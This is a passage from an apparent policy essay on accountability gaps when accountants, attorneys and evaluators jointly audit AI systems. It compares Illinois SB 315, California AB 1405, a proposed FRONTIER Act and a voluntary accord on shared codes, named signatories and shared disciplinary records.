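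The accountants, the evaluator and the attorneys may each have done careful work, but the public is now using a more dangerous system than the one the developer tested. The accountants did not know that the feature mattered, the evaluator did not know the developer had released it, and the attorneys did not know how it affected the score. Someone who knew all three facts would at least have questioned the attorneys' reading of the framework, and might have reported the missing test as a material deviation.

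After an accident, the accountants, the attorneys and the evaluator could each blame the others. The accountancy board could discipline the accountants, and a state court or bar authority could discipline the attorneys, but in Illinois nobody could take away the evaluator's right to work. In California, the evaluator might need its own registration if its work counted as conducting a covered audit, but AB 1405 does not mention subcontractors.

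A court might eventually have to decide who was responsible. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) warns that AI auditors could become expert witnesses or even co-defendants if someone challenges an audit as incomplete or inaccurate. The court would consider the evidence together, but only after the harm had happened.

### Conditions for useful overlap

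Overlapping credentials are more likely to produce accountability if everyone working on an audit follows one shared code. Professionals can keep their own additional rules, as attorneys and CPAs do in tax. The shared code should settle what the audit depends on, such as independence, evidence and what team members must tell each other.

The law should also name one signatory, who must collect the team's findings and answer for the conclusion. Team members would then be less likely to assume that someone else has checked. Naming a signatory should not excuse others who are responsible for the audit. In California, if an accounting firm sells attestation services but has no licensed owner authorized to sign the reports, the state accountancy board holds its licensed owners as responsible as the licensees who did the work (*Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 5062.3*, 2024).

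The authorities need to share disciplinary records, and a sanction from one should make the others review the person's right to practise. An automatic ban would go too far, because an accountant might lose a licence for something unrelated to AI auditing, and the first authority might have made a mistake. Circular 230's expedited procedure is a reasonable compromise, because the practitioner can still contest the suspension.

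| Scheme | One shared code | Named responsible signatory | Shared disciplinary records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Circular 230** (for comparison) | Yes, for all three tax professions | Usually, for returns prepared for pay | Yes; state discipline can lead to IRS suspension, and the IRS publishes its sanctions |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Partly; one set of conditions, but no defined audit standard | Yes, the lead auditor | None |
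| **California AB 1405** | No; accountants follow their own standards | Partly; the signatory may be a firm | Partly; the agency notifies the accountancy board, which reports back on that case |
| **FRONTIER Act** (not enacted) | Partly; rules for IVOs would not cover the yearly compliance auditors | Yes, the IVO's lead partner | Mostly left to regulations |
| **White House Accord** (voluntary) | None | None specified | None |

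The Illinois Act is strongest on who signs the report, but it does not require the other participants to tell the lead auditor everything relevant they find. It also does not require the report to include anyone's disciplinary history. An Illinois developer could still hire a firm that California had removed from its register, provided the firm met the Illinois conditions on competence and independence.

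California has the better disciplinary link but the weaker rule on signing. AB 1405 defines an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, so a company could sign the required statement without naming an individual. Accountants' attestation reports also ordinarily carry the firm's signature. The state's companion chatbot law is stricter because it requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

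The FRONTIER Act could meet all the conditions for IVOs if the regulations were well written. The regulations would need to bind every specialist on the team, whatever other licences they held, and let the government exclude a partner whose misconduct had caused an earlier IVO to lose its licence. The yearly compliance auditors would still need a similar code. Without one, a developer could have one audit team subject to federal discipline and another that answered only to the developer.

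Some of the gaps would be easy to close without a new licence. California's agency could use its rulemaking power to require registered auditors to report any professional sanction within a short period, and could publish the sanction beside their entry. Illinois could require each audit report to disclose the participants' credentials and past sanctions, and require the lead auditor to confirm that every specialist had shared any finding that might change the conclusion. In the example, that last requirement would have given the evaluator a reason to mention the search feature, and the attorneys a reason to mention that the developer had released it.
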